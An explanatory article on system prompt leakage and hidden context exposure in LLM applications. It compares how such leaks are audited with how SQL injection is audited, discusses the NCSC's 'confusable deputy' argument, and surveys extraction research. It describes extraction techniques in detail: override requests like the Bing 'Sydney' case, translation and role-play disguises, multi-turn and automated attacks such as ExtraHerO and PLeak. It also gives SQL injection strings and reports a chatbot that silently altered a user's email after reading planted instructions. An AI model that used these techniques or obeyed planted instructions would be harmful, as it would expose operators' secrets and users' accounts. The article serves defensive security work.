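# Prompt leakage as a security finding: why SQL-injection-style audit reports do not cover LLM applications

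## What is a system prompt, and what counts as a leak?

Prompt leakage is the disclosure of text that an application sends to a large language model (LLM) but that its developer did not intend users to see. An LLM is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a passage. Companies use LLMs to build chatbots, coding assistants and document tools by sending the model instructions along with whatever the user types. These instructions include the system prompt, which the developer places before the user's messages to set the model's role, rules and tools. Most users never see the system prompt, but some have obtained one just by asking the model to repeat it.

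Security auditors often report such a disclosure in a format developed for web applications, a list of findings that each give a flaw, its evidence, its severity and its remedy. The format works well for SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a command to the site's database. The auditor can point to the faulty code, repeat the attack and check that the repair holds. With a system prompt, even determining what has leaked is harder, because the model needs the prompt as input and can reveal its content without quoting it.

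### The anatomy of a request

A fictional online retailer has a support assistant on its website. The developer's system prompt, about a page long, sets the assistant's tone, limits it to the retailer's products and orders, and contains a refund rule: the assistant may approve refunds of up to $150, must pass larger ones to staff, and must not tell customers about the limit. The assistant also has a tool that looks up orders by number and a store of help documents on delivery, returns and warranties. A customer whose $180 lamp arrived broken writes to ask for the money back.

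When a customer sends a message, the retailer's server sends the model more than that message. It starts with the system prompt, which is the same for every customer, and adds the tool schema, which describes the lookup function and its parameters. The model cannot run the function itself, so it outputs a call that the server carries out. After the schema, the server adds the earlier turns of the conversation, because the model retains nothing between requests.

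The server then searches the help documents for passages close in meaning to the customer's question and adds the best matches to the model's input, a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It adds the new message about the lamp last. If the model outputs a call to the lookup function, the server runs the function, appends the order record and sends the whole input again, so one question can produce two requests.

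| Part of the request | Usual role label | Content at the retailer | Does the customer see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | System | Tone, permitted topics, the $150 refund rule | No |
| Tool schema | Separate field for tools | Name and purpose of the order lookup; one parameter, the order number | No |
| Earlier turns | User and assistant | A greeting and a question about delivery times | Yes |
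| Retrieved documents | Varies; often inside a system or user message | Two passages from the help document on damaged goods | No |
| New user message | User | The request for a $180 refund | Yes |
| Tool result (second request only) | Tool | Items, prices, delivery address and status of the order | No |

All of this text together is the context window. The rows that the application does not show to the customer are its hidden context.

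Role labels differ somewhat between products. *Hidden Context Exposure* (Eric, 2026), a post in a Taiwanese series on LLM application security, uses Ollama, a program for running models on one's own hardware. Ollama accepts messages labeled system, user, assistant and tool, but unlike some other systems, it has no separate label for developer instructions. Eric therefore had to imitate them with a marked block inside the system message. Ollama also passes each tool's name, description and parameters to the model, so tool descriptions are part of the model's input just as the system prompt is.

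Before the model processes any of this, software converts the request into a single sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. The role labels become markers in that sequence. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, an overview of a risk list from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), stresses that the system prompt, the user's input and the retrieved documents do not differ in type there. A database can store a command separately from a customer's name, whereas an LLM receives one text in which markers indicate where each part came from.

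Developers train their models to give those markers weight. This produces the instruction hierarchy, a model's trained tendency to rank system instructions above user requests, and both above retrieved content. If the customer with the lamp insists that the assistant approve $180 on the spot, the model should still follow the $150 rule. But the model learned this tendency from examples, and no separate software enforces it. The hierarchy also governs which instructions the model follows, not which text it may repeat. Eric compares role labels with database permissions and encryption and finds nothing in the labels that would let a model use a passage while being unable to output it. Eric also tested one model by placing an invented policy in turn in the system prompt, the developer block, a retrieved note and a tool description. The model output most of the policy in 19 of 20 extraction attempts,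 with at least four successes out of five for each location.

Text that is never included in the request cannot leak from the context window. The retailer's lookup function needs a password for the order database, and as long as the password stays in the server's configuration, no conversation with the assistant can extract it from the model's input. But if a developer pastes the password into the tool description for convenience, it becomes part of that input and a user could extract it, although the chat window looks the same.

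### Verbatim, paraphrased, partial, inferred

Prompt leakage is the disclosure of the system prompt or of information in it, whether word for word, in paraphrase or by inference. In the plainest case, the assistant prints the retailer's full page of instructions verbatim. An exact text search can miss even this kind of leak. In nine of Eric's runs, the model reproduced the hidden policy but put a backslash before each underscore in an identifying code, a common habit in formatted text. A program searching for the exact code missed all nine, although a person reading the screen would have seen practically the same string.

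A system prompt can leak through a paraphrase or translation that repeats none of its sentences. If the assistant explains in French that it can grant refunds of up to 150 dollars by itself and that a colleague decides on anything above that, it has revealed the refund rule. Software that compares replies with the text of the system prompt would probably miss this leak.

Disclosure can also be partial, and the amount of text disclosed is a poor measure of its importance. The retailer loses nothing if a customer obtains the three paragraphs on tone and greetings, because the line with the refund limit is the only part it wanted to keep secret. An auditor who reports that 10% of a system prompt leaked tells the client very little without identifying the leaked text.

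Users can infer a rule in the system prompt without seeing any of the hidden text. A customer, or several customers comparing notes, can ask for refunds of different sizes and note the amount at which the assistant starts handing the case to staff. After a handful of conversations, they will know the refund limit to within a few dollars. OWASP's entry *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* says that attackers who use a system and observe the results "will almost certainly be able to determine many of the guardrails".

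The conference paper *Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks* (2026) extends this point to private data that an application places in the context window, such as health records and financial documents. It shows that replies can contain exploitable statistical signals about this data even when the model never reveals a secret verbatim, and that an adversary can read those signals without manipulating the prompt.

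Arguably, every working system reveals its rules by following them. When customers notice that a shop waives the delivery fee above $50, the shop has not suffered a security breach. The same is true of the refund limit, up to a point. The retailer wants the assistant to pass larger refunds to staff, and customers can work out the limit from that behaviour, which no instruction to keep quiet can prevent. It therefore makes sense to treat inference as a form of leakage, since the information does get out, but to keep it separate from extraction of the text, which a better refusal might stop.

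A model asked for its instructions may invent a plausible system prompt, which looks like a leak but isn't one. It can do this because many real system prompts are public, and OWASP links to several collections of them. The retailer's assistant might produce a list of rules about politeness, returns within 30 days and respect for privacy, based partly on the help documents in its context window and partly on what such prompts generally contain. Some of the rules may be correct. An auditor with access to the real system prompt can compare the two texts, but an outsider has only the model's output, and its fluency and official tone don't show that it is authentic.

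### Injection, jailbreaking and training-data extraction

The most common cause of leakage is prompt injection, which is input that makes the model follow an attacker's instruction instead of the developer's. The injection is direct if the user types it and indirect if someone plants it in content the model reads, such as a web page or an email. Some definitions are wider. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) also includes input from legitimate users that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, so some injections would be accidental.

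An injection does not have to leak anything. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes an algebra quiz with five printed questions and a sixth problem that was invisible on the page but present in the text that software extracts from the PDF. Two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, prepared complete answer sheets for the quiz and both solved the sixth problem too, so the hidden text changed their work without exposing a system prompt.

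The consequences of injection can be much worse than extra algebra. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026) reproduces a passage from OWASP's 2026 edition about text that an attacker plants in a support ticket or feedback form so that another user's LLM acts on it with that user's higher privileges. A retailer that let a second assistant summarise complaints for its staff would be open to this attack. Leakage can also happen without injection, as when customers work out the refund limit from ordinary requests.

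In jailbreaking, the attacker instead wants the model to produce content or behaviour that its safety training is there to prevent. Someone who gets the retailer's assistant to write instructions for a weapon has jailbroken the model without extracting its system prompt. People confuse the terms partly because the techniques overlap, and researchers do not all use them in the same way. *Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks*, for instance, uses "jailbreaking" for attacks that induce a model to disclose its hidden context directly, which in the terms used here is leakage, usually through injection. Anyone comparing results across papers or audit reports therefore has to check what each attacker was trying to obtain.

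In training-data extraction, an attacker gets a model to reproduce passages it memorised during training. That text comes from the model's weights, the numbers that store the results of training, whereas leaked hidden context comes from the current request. This difference determines who can fix the problem. The retailer can delete a line from its system prompt in an afternoon, but it cannot remove a memorised phone number from a model that another company trained. If the retailer had trained the model further on its own old support tickets, it would be responsible for dealing with any leak of that data.

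### From "Sydney" to Hidden Context Exposure

One of the early public cases came in February 2023, shortly after Microsoft launched Bing Chat. According to *Day 10｜Hidden Context Exposure* (chichi0513, 2026), the Stanford student Kevin Liu asked the chatbot to disregard its previous instructions and output the text that came before the conversation. The chatbot returned its initial prompt, which contained Microsoft's rules for how it should introduce itself and limit its answers. The prompt also included the chatbot's internal code name, Sydney, and a rule against disclosing it. The news site Ars Technica reported and verified the leak at the time. The case was a direct prompt injection that led to a largely verbatim disclosure, and for some years most people pictured the problem this way.

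OWASP gave prompt leakage its own entry, LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage, in the 2025 edition of its Top 10 for LLM applications. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains that this list does for LLM software what OWASP's older Top 10 does for web applications. The entry covered sensitive material in the instructions that steer a model. Its examples included credentials, the type of database behind a tool, the wording of a content filter, the permissions of an administrator role, and a bank chatbot whose prompt states a daily transaction limit of $5,000. OWASP already held in that edition that the real risk lies in what the prompt contains and what the application relies on it to enforce, rather than in the disclosure itself.

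The 2026 edition replaced this entry with LLM08:2026 Hidden Context Exposure. OWASP (2026) dates its page for the new edition 3 August, while Infosecurity Magazine gives the publication date as 4 August. The new entry covers more kinds of text and more ways of exposing it. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's article that quotes the new edition at several points, hidden context now includes developer instructions, tool and function schemas, policy text that the application retrieves from document stores or configuration, and anything else in the context window that the end user cannot see. In Eric's rendering, the definition covers unauthorised extraction, inference or reconstruction, so it includes the customers who deduce the retailer's refund limit even though the assistant never recites any of the hidden text.

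Read literally, that would make almost any observation of a chatbot an exposure. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a training page on the new entry, treats exposure as relevant to security when the context contains or reveals secrets, policy logic, tool definitions, trust boundaries or other details that materially increase what an attacker can do. The retailer's greeting style doesn't meet that threshold, but the refund limit and the order-lookup schema might.

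A recent case shows why the older name, from 2025, had become too narrow. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes a customer's support assistant that refused every direct question about itself and never revealed its system prompt, but disclosed its tool calls, the documents it had retrieved and the output of its safety classifier. A tester who went only by the older name might have passed that assistant.

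The wider entry also overlaps with others on the list. Eric treats Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM02) as being about what leaks, and Hidden Context Exposure (LLM08) as a particularly common source of those leaks. A database password in the retailer's tool description would belong under both. Another customer's delivery address in a tool result belongs mainly under LLM02, whatever part of the context window it came from.

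The fall from seventh place to eighth is weak evidence of how often such leaks happen. Invicti reports that a vote among practitioners made up three quarters of the ranking and 7,714 recorded incidents the remaining quarter. The renumbering also makes "LLM07" and "LLM08" ambiguous in an audit report that doesn't give the year. LLM07 is Misinformation in the 2026 edition, and until August 2026 LLM08 meant weaknesses in vector databases and embeddings, the numerical representations behind most RAG search.

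## Why does a report format built for SQL injection not fit?

Besides the support assistant, the retailer's website has a page where signed-in customers can search their past orders by product name. If that page had a SQL injection flaw, an auditor could describe it, prove it and confirm the fix in about a page. The report can be that short because databases behave in ways that language models don't.

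### One injection, from query to retest

When a customer searches, the server takes the customer's number from the login session and the product name from the search box. It then builds a database query by concatenation, which means joining pieces of text end to end. If customer 1042 searches for "lamp", the database receives this query:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 1042 AND item = 'lamp'
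```

The query selects every order that belongs to customer 1042 and has the item name "lamp". The quotation marks tell the database where the product name begins and ends. But the server copies whatever the customer types into the space between them, including more quotation marks. A customer who types `lamp' OR 'a'='a` ends the product name early, and the rest of the input becomes part of the command:

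```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 1042 AND item = 'lamp' OR 'a'='a'
```

Databases evaluate AND before OR, so the query selects any order that is a lamp bought by customer 1042, and also any order for which 'a' equals 'a'. The second condition is true of every order in the table, so the page lists the purchases and addresses of all the retailer's customers. MITRE's *CWE-89*, the SQL injection entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes almost the same case.

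The developer could try to block quotation marks, but customers have honest uses for them. MITRE gives the example of the surname O'Reilly, and a customer of the retailer might search for a "children's lamp". A parameterised query avoids the problem, because the developer writes the whole command in advance and leaves placeholders for the values:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer_id = ? AND item = ?
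```

The database fixes the structure of the query before it takes in the customer number and product name as values. If someone now enters the hostile text, the database looks for a product with that name, quotation marks included, and finds none. According to OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a database that receives its queries this way will always distinguish code from data, whatever the user types.

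The auditor now has to write this up. OWASP's *Reporting*, a chapter in version 4.2 of its Web Security Testing Guide, suggests giving each finding a reference number, a title, a likelihood, an impact, a risk level, a description detailed enough for an engineer to reproduce the flaw, and steps for repairing it. The same chapter in version 4.1, also titled OWASP's *Reporting*, lists the affected item and screenshots or command lines as well. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, from the US standards agency, adds the root cause and describes how to verify the repair. Combined, these recommendations produce an entry like this one:

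| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference and title | F-07, SQL injection in order search |
| Weakness class | CWE-89 |
| Affected item | The `item` parameter of the order-search page |
| Evidence | Signed in as a test customer with two orders, the auditor searched for `lamp' OR 'a'='a`. The page listed other customers' orders. Screenshot attached, addresses masked. |
| Severity | CVSS 3.1 score 6.5, medium (AV:N/AC:L/PR:L/UI:N/S:U/C:H/I:N/A:N) |
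| Root cause | The server joins the search text to the query by concatenation. |
| Fix | Use a parameterised query. Limit the page's database account to the tables it needs. |
| Retest | The auditor repeated the search after the repair. The page found no matching orders. |

CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates severity from 0 to 10. The string of letters after the score records the reasons for it. In this entry, the letters mean that any signed-in customer can carry out the attack over the internet and read a great deal of confidential data, but not change it. OWASP treats the score as optional and describes its report layout as one possible approach, so auditors vary the details. Still, a developer who receives this entry knows where to look, what to change and how to check that the change worked.

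### Filling in the same form for a leaked refund limit

Suppose the auditor also gets the support assistant to reveal its $150 refund limit and starts a second entry with the same fields. The "affected item" field is already hard to fill in, because the limit is in the system prompt, the auditor obtained it through the chat box, and the model disclosed it, but none of these contains a faulty line of code. Moving the rule elsewhere in the context window probably wouldn't help, since Eric's test model disclosed an invented policy from each of four places.

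The auditor can at least name the sentence that contains the refund limit. For a password that a developer pasted into a tool description, naming the location would be enough, because deleting the password ends the exposure. But the model's readiness to disclose content has no such location. The entry should also name the model. In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) built a test application called TicketOracle and tried to make its LLM send web requests to addresses that an attacker chose. Across five attack scenarios and seven models, susceptibility varied substantially from model to model. They tested forged requests rather than leaks, but leakage probably depends on the model at least as much.

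The "evidence" field assumes that the same input gives the same result. A database with the same records returns the same rows for the same query. Some SQL injections even work on more than one program. MITRE cites a 2008 attack in which a single string compromised many web servers running different software. An LLM, by contrast, calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software around it usually picks one partly at random, so the model may refuse a request once and leak its prompt when the same request is repeated.

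A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects an LLM's output, and at zero the software should always pick the most probable token. Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023), in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, still saw slight variation at zero, so they ran each attack 30 times. They tested seven attacks on two chatbot designs, in 13 combinations. Twelve succeeded every time, and the other succeeded in 60% of attempts. The model was GPT-3.5, so the rates are weak evidence about current products. But they show that an LLM attack can be as repeatable as a database attack or much less so, and that an auditor who tries it once can't tell which.

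*AI security testing*, part of the OWASP AI Exchange's guide to AI security, therefore calls for testers of LLM agents to report how often an attack worked instead of a single pass or fail. The number of attempts needed for a trustworthy rate is a statistical question. Repeating the input is also difficult in practice, because an auditor who types the same sentence into a new chat may give the model different earlier turns and help documents. A fair repetition needs a record of the full request.

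On the order-search page, the auditor knows at once that the attack has worked, because strangers' addresses appear on the screen. Conventional testing also has doubtful cases, and NIST warns that automated tools can produce many false positives, which assessors then have to check. But the developer can settle most disputes about a SQL injection by reading the query that reached the database. No similar record shows whether a chatbot's reply counts as a leak. The reply may translate the refund rule, hint at it or state a plausible but made-up rule.

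OWASP AI Exchange recommends pairing each attack with an automatic check of the output, such as searching for any series of digits when the attack is meant to extract a phone number. At the retailer, that check would flag every order number. A search for "150" would flag a $150 chair and miss a limit that the assistant spelled out in words. OWASP AI Exchange accepts that a person or another generative model has to judge some outputs. Even an auditor who has the system prompt is making a judgement, and the client should be able to see how the auditor reached it.

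The "fix" field is a bigger problem. Parameterising a SQL query prevents injection in that query. OWASP notes that placeholders can't stand for table names, column names or sort direction, but the developer can restrict those to a fixed list of permitted values. The retailer has no equivalent fix for its system prompt, because the model has to read the refund rule to apply it. The instruction to keep the limit secret is only more text for the model to weigh against the customer's message.

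Pedro and colleagues tested a comparable safeguard. They instructed a chatbot never to change its database and to refuse any request to do so. The chatbot refused when they bluntly told it to disregard its instructions and delete a table, but it deleted the table after they sent a longer message imitating the record of an earlier, successful deletion. The researchers knew of no way to write a prompt that would be provably secure against every possible input.

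The only complete fix for leakage of the refund rule's text is to remove it from the context window. Ordinary server code can compare each refund with the limit and send larger ones to staff, so the model never needs the number. Attackers could then no longer extract the text, but they could still infer the rule, and a report form with a single box for "fixed" can't record that difference.

Finally, an auditor's result is supposed to stay valid until somebody changes the code. OWASP's sample disclaimer qualifies this by calling a security test a "point in time" assessment. The caveat matters little for the order-search page, because new attack strings won't make it vulnerable again as long as the query stays parameterised. The assistant may behave differently next month even if the retailer's programmers change nothing, because the provider has updated the model or a colleague has added a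 help document. Someone may also publish a better extraction technique. OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to use the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as the live system, and to rerun the tests regularly with an updated set of attacks.

This also weakens the retest. NIST says that testers can verify a repair only by repeating the original test exactly. That is good advice for SQL injection, because a parameterised query that defeats the original string defeats the others too. But if the auditor repeats one message to the assistant and gets a refusal, the result shows only that the assistant refused that wording once. A developer could pass the retest by blocking the auditor's exact phrase, even if every paraphrase still worked.

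### The confused deputy

Most of these difficulties have a common cause. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has published an argument about it that draws on the confused deputy, an older idea in computer security. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* introduces the idea with a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. Users could have the compiler write debugging notes to a file of their choice. The compiler also kept statistics in a system directory, so the operating system let it write files there.

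Tymshare's billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging notes. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy couldn't find a faulty line in the compiler. The code that wrote the notes was originally correct and became unsafe only when Tymshare gave the compiler access to the directory. The compiler had authority from both the user and the system, and it couldn't indicate which it was using for a particular file. A programmer could have added a check for the billing file's name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and each new one would have needed another check.

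Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The user has to give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user without one for the billing records can't make the compiler write to them, even if they know the file's name.

The retailer's assistant would be a confused deputy if its lookup function could read any order in the database. A customer could give it a stranger's order number and use the assistant's access to read an order that their own account couldn't. The server can prevent this, whatever the model outputs, by checking that each order belongs to the signed-in customer.

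### The NCSC's argument

The NCSC made its argument in a December 2025 blog post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, its technical director for platforms research. The post addresses security professionals who assume that the two attacks are conceptually alike. The assumption is understandable. In David C's example, a recruiter's system instructs an LLM to score CVs, and an applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, which it does. The CV was supposed to be data, but the system treated part of it as an instruction, just as the order-search page did with the product name.

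The difference lies in how the two systems work internally. A database engine executes instructions and stores or compares data. A parameterised query can keep instructions and data apart because they are already distinct in the engine. David C makes the same point about cross-site scripting, in which a web page runs an attacker's code in a visitor's browser, and about buffer overflows, in which data spills into memory that a program uses for other purposes.

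An LLM predicts the next token from the text it is given, whoever wrote that text. Developers can mark passages as data, run a detector for suspicious input, or train the model to favour instructions. David C regards all of these as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that doesn't have one, and concludes that developers may never be able to rule out prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

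David C therefore proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy could fix the compiler by making it show whose authority it was using. David C sees no such fix for LLMs, only ways to make confusion rarer and less harmful. The most important is to surround the model with deterministic safeguards, ordinary code that applies the same rule every time, to limit the damage a confused model can do. If the remaining risk is too high for the business, an LLM may be the wrong tool. David C also warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

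An auditor who accepts this argument can't expect to mark every finding "resolved". David C tells security teams to treat prompt injection as a residual risk, one that remains after the recommended fixes are in place. Fixes can only lower the risk from a prompt injection finding, whereas the order-search finding can be closed for good.

The post is mainly about models that take actions, but one rule David C recommends can also be applied to leaks. The rule, from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model processing information from a party should have only that party's privileges. If reading counts as a privilege, the context window of an assistant that talks to customers should contain nothing a customer may not see. The retailer would have to write its system prompt as if it were going to publish it.

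### How well the argument holds up

Researchers who compare prompt injection to SQL injection have good grounds, though David C calls the comparison dangerous. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) describes an application that takes a prompt *p* and some user data *d*, concatenates them as *p*||*d*, and runs the model on the result. The order-search page joined its query and the product name in the same way. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) describes prompt injection as an evolution of the classical injection flaws, since in both cases a system treats data as instructions.

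The two sides disagree less than David C's title suggests. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) groups SQL injection and prompt injection among failures that arise when one channel carries commands and data with no structural boundary between them. It lists parameterised queries as the solution for SQL injection and marks the solution for prompt injection as "open". The comparison explains well how the flaw arises, but it becomes dangerous when a developer or auditor expects the SQL injection remedy to work for prompt injection too.

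The remedy for SQL injection doesn't carry over to LLM applications because it relies on SQL's grammar. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* and *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) both emphasise that a parser with exact rules reads each database query. Those rules determine whether a quotation mark ends a piece of text. English has no punctuation mark that turns a statement into an order. A customer who writes "refunds above $150 go to a manager, right?" may be asking an honest question, guessing, or trying to get the hidden rule confirmed, and no parser can tell which.

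David C's claim that LLMs make no distinction between instructions and data is too strong as a description of their behaviour. Training has given models an instruction hierarchy, and they resist some attacks. Pedro and colleagues found that their chatbot refused the direct order to delete a table. They also changed a stranger's email address through GPT-3.5 but couldn't reproduce that attack on GPT-4. These results show that a model may follow one instruction and refuse another that asks for the same thing. They don't isolate the effect of instruction-hierarchy training, because the models differed in other ways too.

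The boundary that training produces is partial and statistical. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes role labels, delimiters and written warnings as useful but not as a hard security boundary. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* is more pessimistic. It cites measurements in which neither prompting nor fine-tuning reliably made models separate instructions from data, and concludes that the separation has to come from outside the model. The retailer is better off with a model that refuses most extraction attempts than with one that refuses few, but it still can't rely on those refusals to protect a password, because an attacker who fails can try again.

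*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that better training can't turn the statistical boundary into a firm one, at least in models of the current type. These models convert every token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and they use the same set of embeddings for instructions and data. Unless the architecture enforces a separation, preventing every prompt injection is mathematically impossible. The paper compares this to computers that keep programs and data in the same memory, which can't tell one from the other without outside enforcement.

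The proof rules out a guarantee but not a very low failure rate, and it does not cover models with a different architecture. The *Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey* lists designs that researchers could pursue, such as blocks of text that the model can read but not obey, and context windows with typed regions. David C's post is also about current LLMs, so "inherently confusable" may not apply to every future model.

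Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would reveal the refund limit, because users could infer it from which refunds the model passed to staff. The NCSC's argument therefore covers leaks by injection but not leaks by inference.

### Ordinary flaws, including SQL that the model writes

An LLM application is still a web application, so an auditor who tests only the chat window will miss the faulty order search next to it. The assistant can also give attackers a new route to familiar flaws. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian argue that the LLM usually passes the attacker's influence to another component that accepts the model's output without checking it, rather than creating the underlying vulnerability itself.

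Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a demonstration against the chatbot DeepSeek. The attacker sent it encoded web page code and asked it to return only the decoded text. The chat page then ran the reply as live code instead of displaying it as plain text, so the code could read the user's login token and cookies. This was ordinary cross-site scripting, although a model had prepared the code, and the developer can fix it in the usual way, by encoding the model's output before the page displays it. They also cite a research project that found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks for building LLM applications. Eleven of the vulnerabilities received identifiers in CVE, the standard public register of software vulnerabilities, so the conventional reporting system could evidently accommodate them.

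SQL injection can also occur this way. Pedro and colleagues studied a job-listings site whose chatbot used LangChain, software that connects LLMs to other programs. For each question, LangChain sent the model a description of the database with instructions to write a query. LangChain then ran the query and sent the rows back to the model, which wrote the answer. The chatbot's database account had permission to read and change every table.

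With LangChain's standard instructions, an attacker needed no knowledge of SQL. They could ask in plain English to change somebody's phone number, and the model wrote the command. The researchers then instructed the model to return only the signed-in user's records. When the attacker, signed in as user 1, asked for user 2's email address, the model wrote a query for a record belonging to both users, and the database correctly returned nothing. The attacker then claimed to be user 2, and the model dropped the restriction.

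The attacker didn't have to use the chatbot. Pedro and colleagues put instructions into the text of a job advertisement. When another user asked the chatbot to describe the available jobs, it read the advertisement, changed a third person's email address and then answered the question without mentioning the change. An attacker could take over the third person's account this way. The attack required a version of the chatbot that could run several queries for one question.

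Parameterised queries offer this chatbot little protection. They work because the developer fixes the structure of the query before user input arrives, but in this chatbot the model writes the query after reading the input. Pedro and colleagues propose restricting the database account's permissions, rewriting the model's queries before they run, having a second LLM check them, or loading the relevant data into the prompt in advance. In their preliminary tests, these defences were effective and the slowdown was acceptable.

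Suppose the retailer replaced its lookup function with a chatbot of this kind. A sensible defence would be to limit the chatbot's database account to the signed-in customer's orders. OWASP recommends limits of this sort for conventional websites too. The auditor could then test the limit without the LLM, by using the same account to query the database directly for other customers' orders. OWASP AI Exchange recommends such direct tests for the controls on an agent's tools, and notes that a control that exists only in the system prompt isn't enforced against injection.

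A finding about that database account fits the conventional format well. The flaw is in the account's permissions, the test gives the same result each time, and the proof is a row the account should not have been able to read. If the permissions were too broad, narrowing them would fix the flaw completely. The auditor could then accurately write "resolved" after the retest, even though an attacker could still trick the model into writing a hostile query. The audit report on the retailer should therefore keep its conventional entries for the order search, the database account and the display of chat replies. The conventional format covers only part of the finding about the leaked refund limit. The auditor can still name the exposed line and recommend its removal, but also has to record the model version, how often the attack worked and what customers can learn after the fix.

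## How are system prompts extracted, and how often does it work?

An auditor reporting how often an attack on the refund limit worked will want a figure to compare it with. Published success rates for extracting secrets from system prompts range from zero to 99%, mostly because studies used different attacks and defined success differently.

### How attackers get the text

The simplest method is a direct request, in which the user asks the model to repeat the text that came before the conversation, as Kevin Liu did with Bing Chat. This works because models need to copy text from the context window for ordinary tasks, such as correcting an email or quoting a returns policy. Many developers therefore add a line to the system prompt forbidding its disclosure.

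Attackers try to extract a system prompt by disguising the request as another task, such as translating, simplifying or summarising the instructions, numbering their lines, or saving them to a file. The model has to recognise that doing the task would disclose the prompt. The disguise can also get past software that checks replies. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) had commercial chatbots answer in languages such as Finnish and Japanese to get past English-only filters. They translated the answers back into English and put more trust in text that agreed across languages.

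Role-play attacks set up a scene in which revealing the system prompt would fit the model's role. The user may pose as a compliance auditor with a case number, or ask the model to write both sides of a conversation between an attacker and a chatbot. Models are good at continuing a scene plausibly, and they can easily draw the chatbot's lines from their own instructions.

Extraction can also take several turns. The user might first get the retailer's assistant to confirm which topics it covers, then ask for the headings of its instructions, then for the content under one heading. Each answer becomes part of the context window, and models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) automated this approach in a program called ExtraHerO, described in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*. The program starts from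 a template of what system prompts usually contain, such as a role, tools, decision rules and an output format. It works on one part at a time, using what it has already obtained. After each reply, an LLM compares the answer with the template, finds the gaps and writes the next question. The program stops when new replies add little.

ExtraHerO is an automatically optimised attack, in which software improves the query. An earlier one, PLeak, uses gradients, which are calculated from a model's weights and show how changing the input would change the output. Software can try far more variations than a person can and find wordings that nobody would think of, but it doesn't always do better. Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, report that their handwritten step-by-step request obtained an exact copy of the prompt 87% of the time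 on a Llama model, against 73% for PLeak. They took PLeak's figure from an earlier paper, so the comparison is loose.

An attacker can also reconstruct the prompt from ordinary outputs, without asking about the instructions. The output2prompt method sends the application a fixed set of questions, and another model infers from the replies what the prompt probably contains. Refusals offer little protection because the application is only doing its normal work. The reconstruction is usually rough. When Li and colleagues tried output2prompt on GPT-4o, it recovered less than 1% of the important terms in the hidden prompts. Customers who test different refund amounts do much better at finding the retailer's refund limit, because they aim their questions at one rule.

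### Tests on prompts the researchers already had

In 2023 most evidence of prompt extraction was anecdotal, and outsiders couldn't easily tell whether a chatbot had recited its instructions or made them up. Zhang and colleagues could check because they supplied the hidden prompts themselves. They used 500 machine-written task instructions, 200 opening messages that people had shared from ChatGPT, and 153 role descriptions, such as one for a food critic. They tested 11 models with up to 105 queries per prompt, five handwritten and 100 paraphrased from those by GPT-4. Attacking one prompt on GPT-4 cost less than a dollar.

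An attacker has to choose one of the 105 replies, so Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to estimate which was genuine, mainly by checking whether the others were consistent with it. They counted a prompt as approximately recovered if the chosen reply contained at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in their original order. By that standard, the average recovery rate ranged from 67.9% for Alpaca-7B to 95.2% for the largest Llama 2 chat model, with GPT-4 at 86.0%. When every sentence had to match exactly, the averages fell to between 42.5% and 74.1%.

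Some of the 11 models received the system prompt marked off from the rest of the input, and others received everything as one undivided text. The markers gave no visible protection. More capable models leaked slightly more, though the correlation was weak (0.28). That made sense at the time, since a model that follows instructions well also follows an attacker's. All 11 models are now old, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

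Das and colleagues ran a similar comparison in May 2025 with five models, three sets of system prompts and three kinds of handwritten query. One kind gave step-by-step directions, another included examples of the desired answer, and the third hid the request between harmless questions. They counted an extraction as successful if the reply and the system prompt had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. This score uses the texts' embeddings to measure how close they are in meaning.

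GPT-4 leaked up to 99.2% of one set of short role descriptions. The newer GPT-4.1 leaked between 28.7% and 40.9% of the same set, depending on the query, but between 63% and 80% of a set of longer prompts. The extraction rate therefore varies even for a single model, depending on its system prompt and the query.

### Tests on live applications

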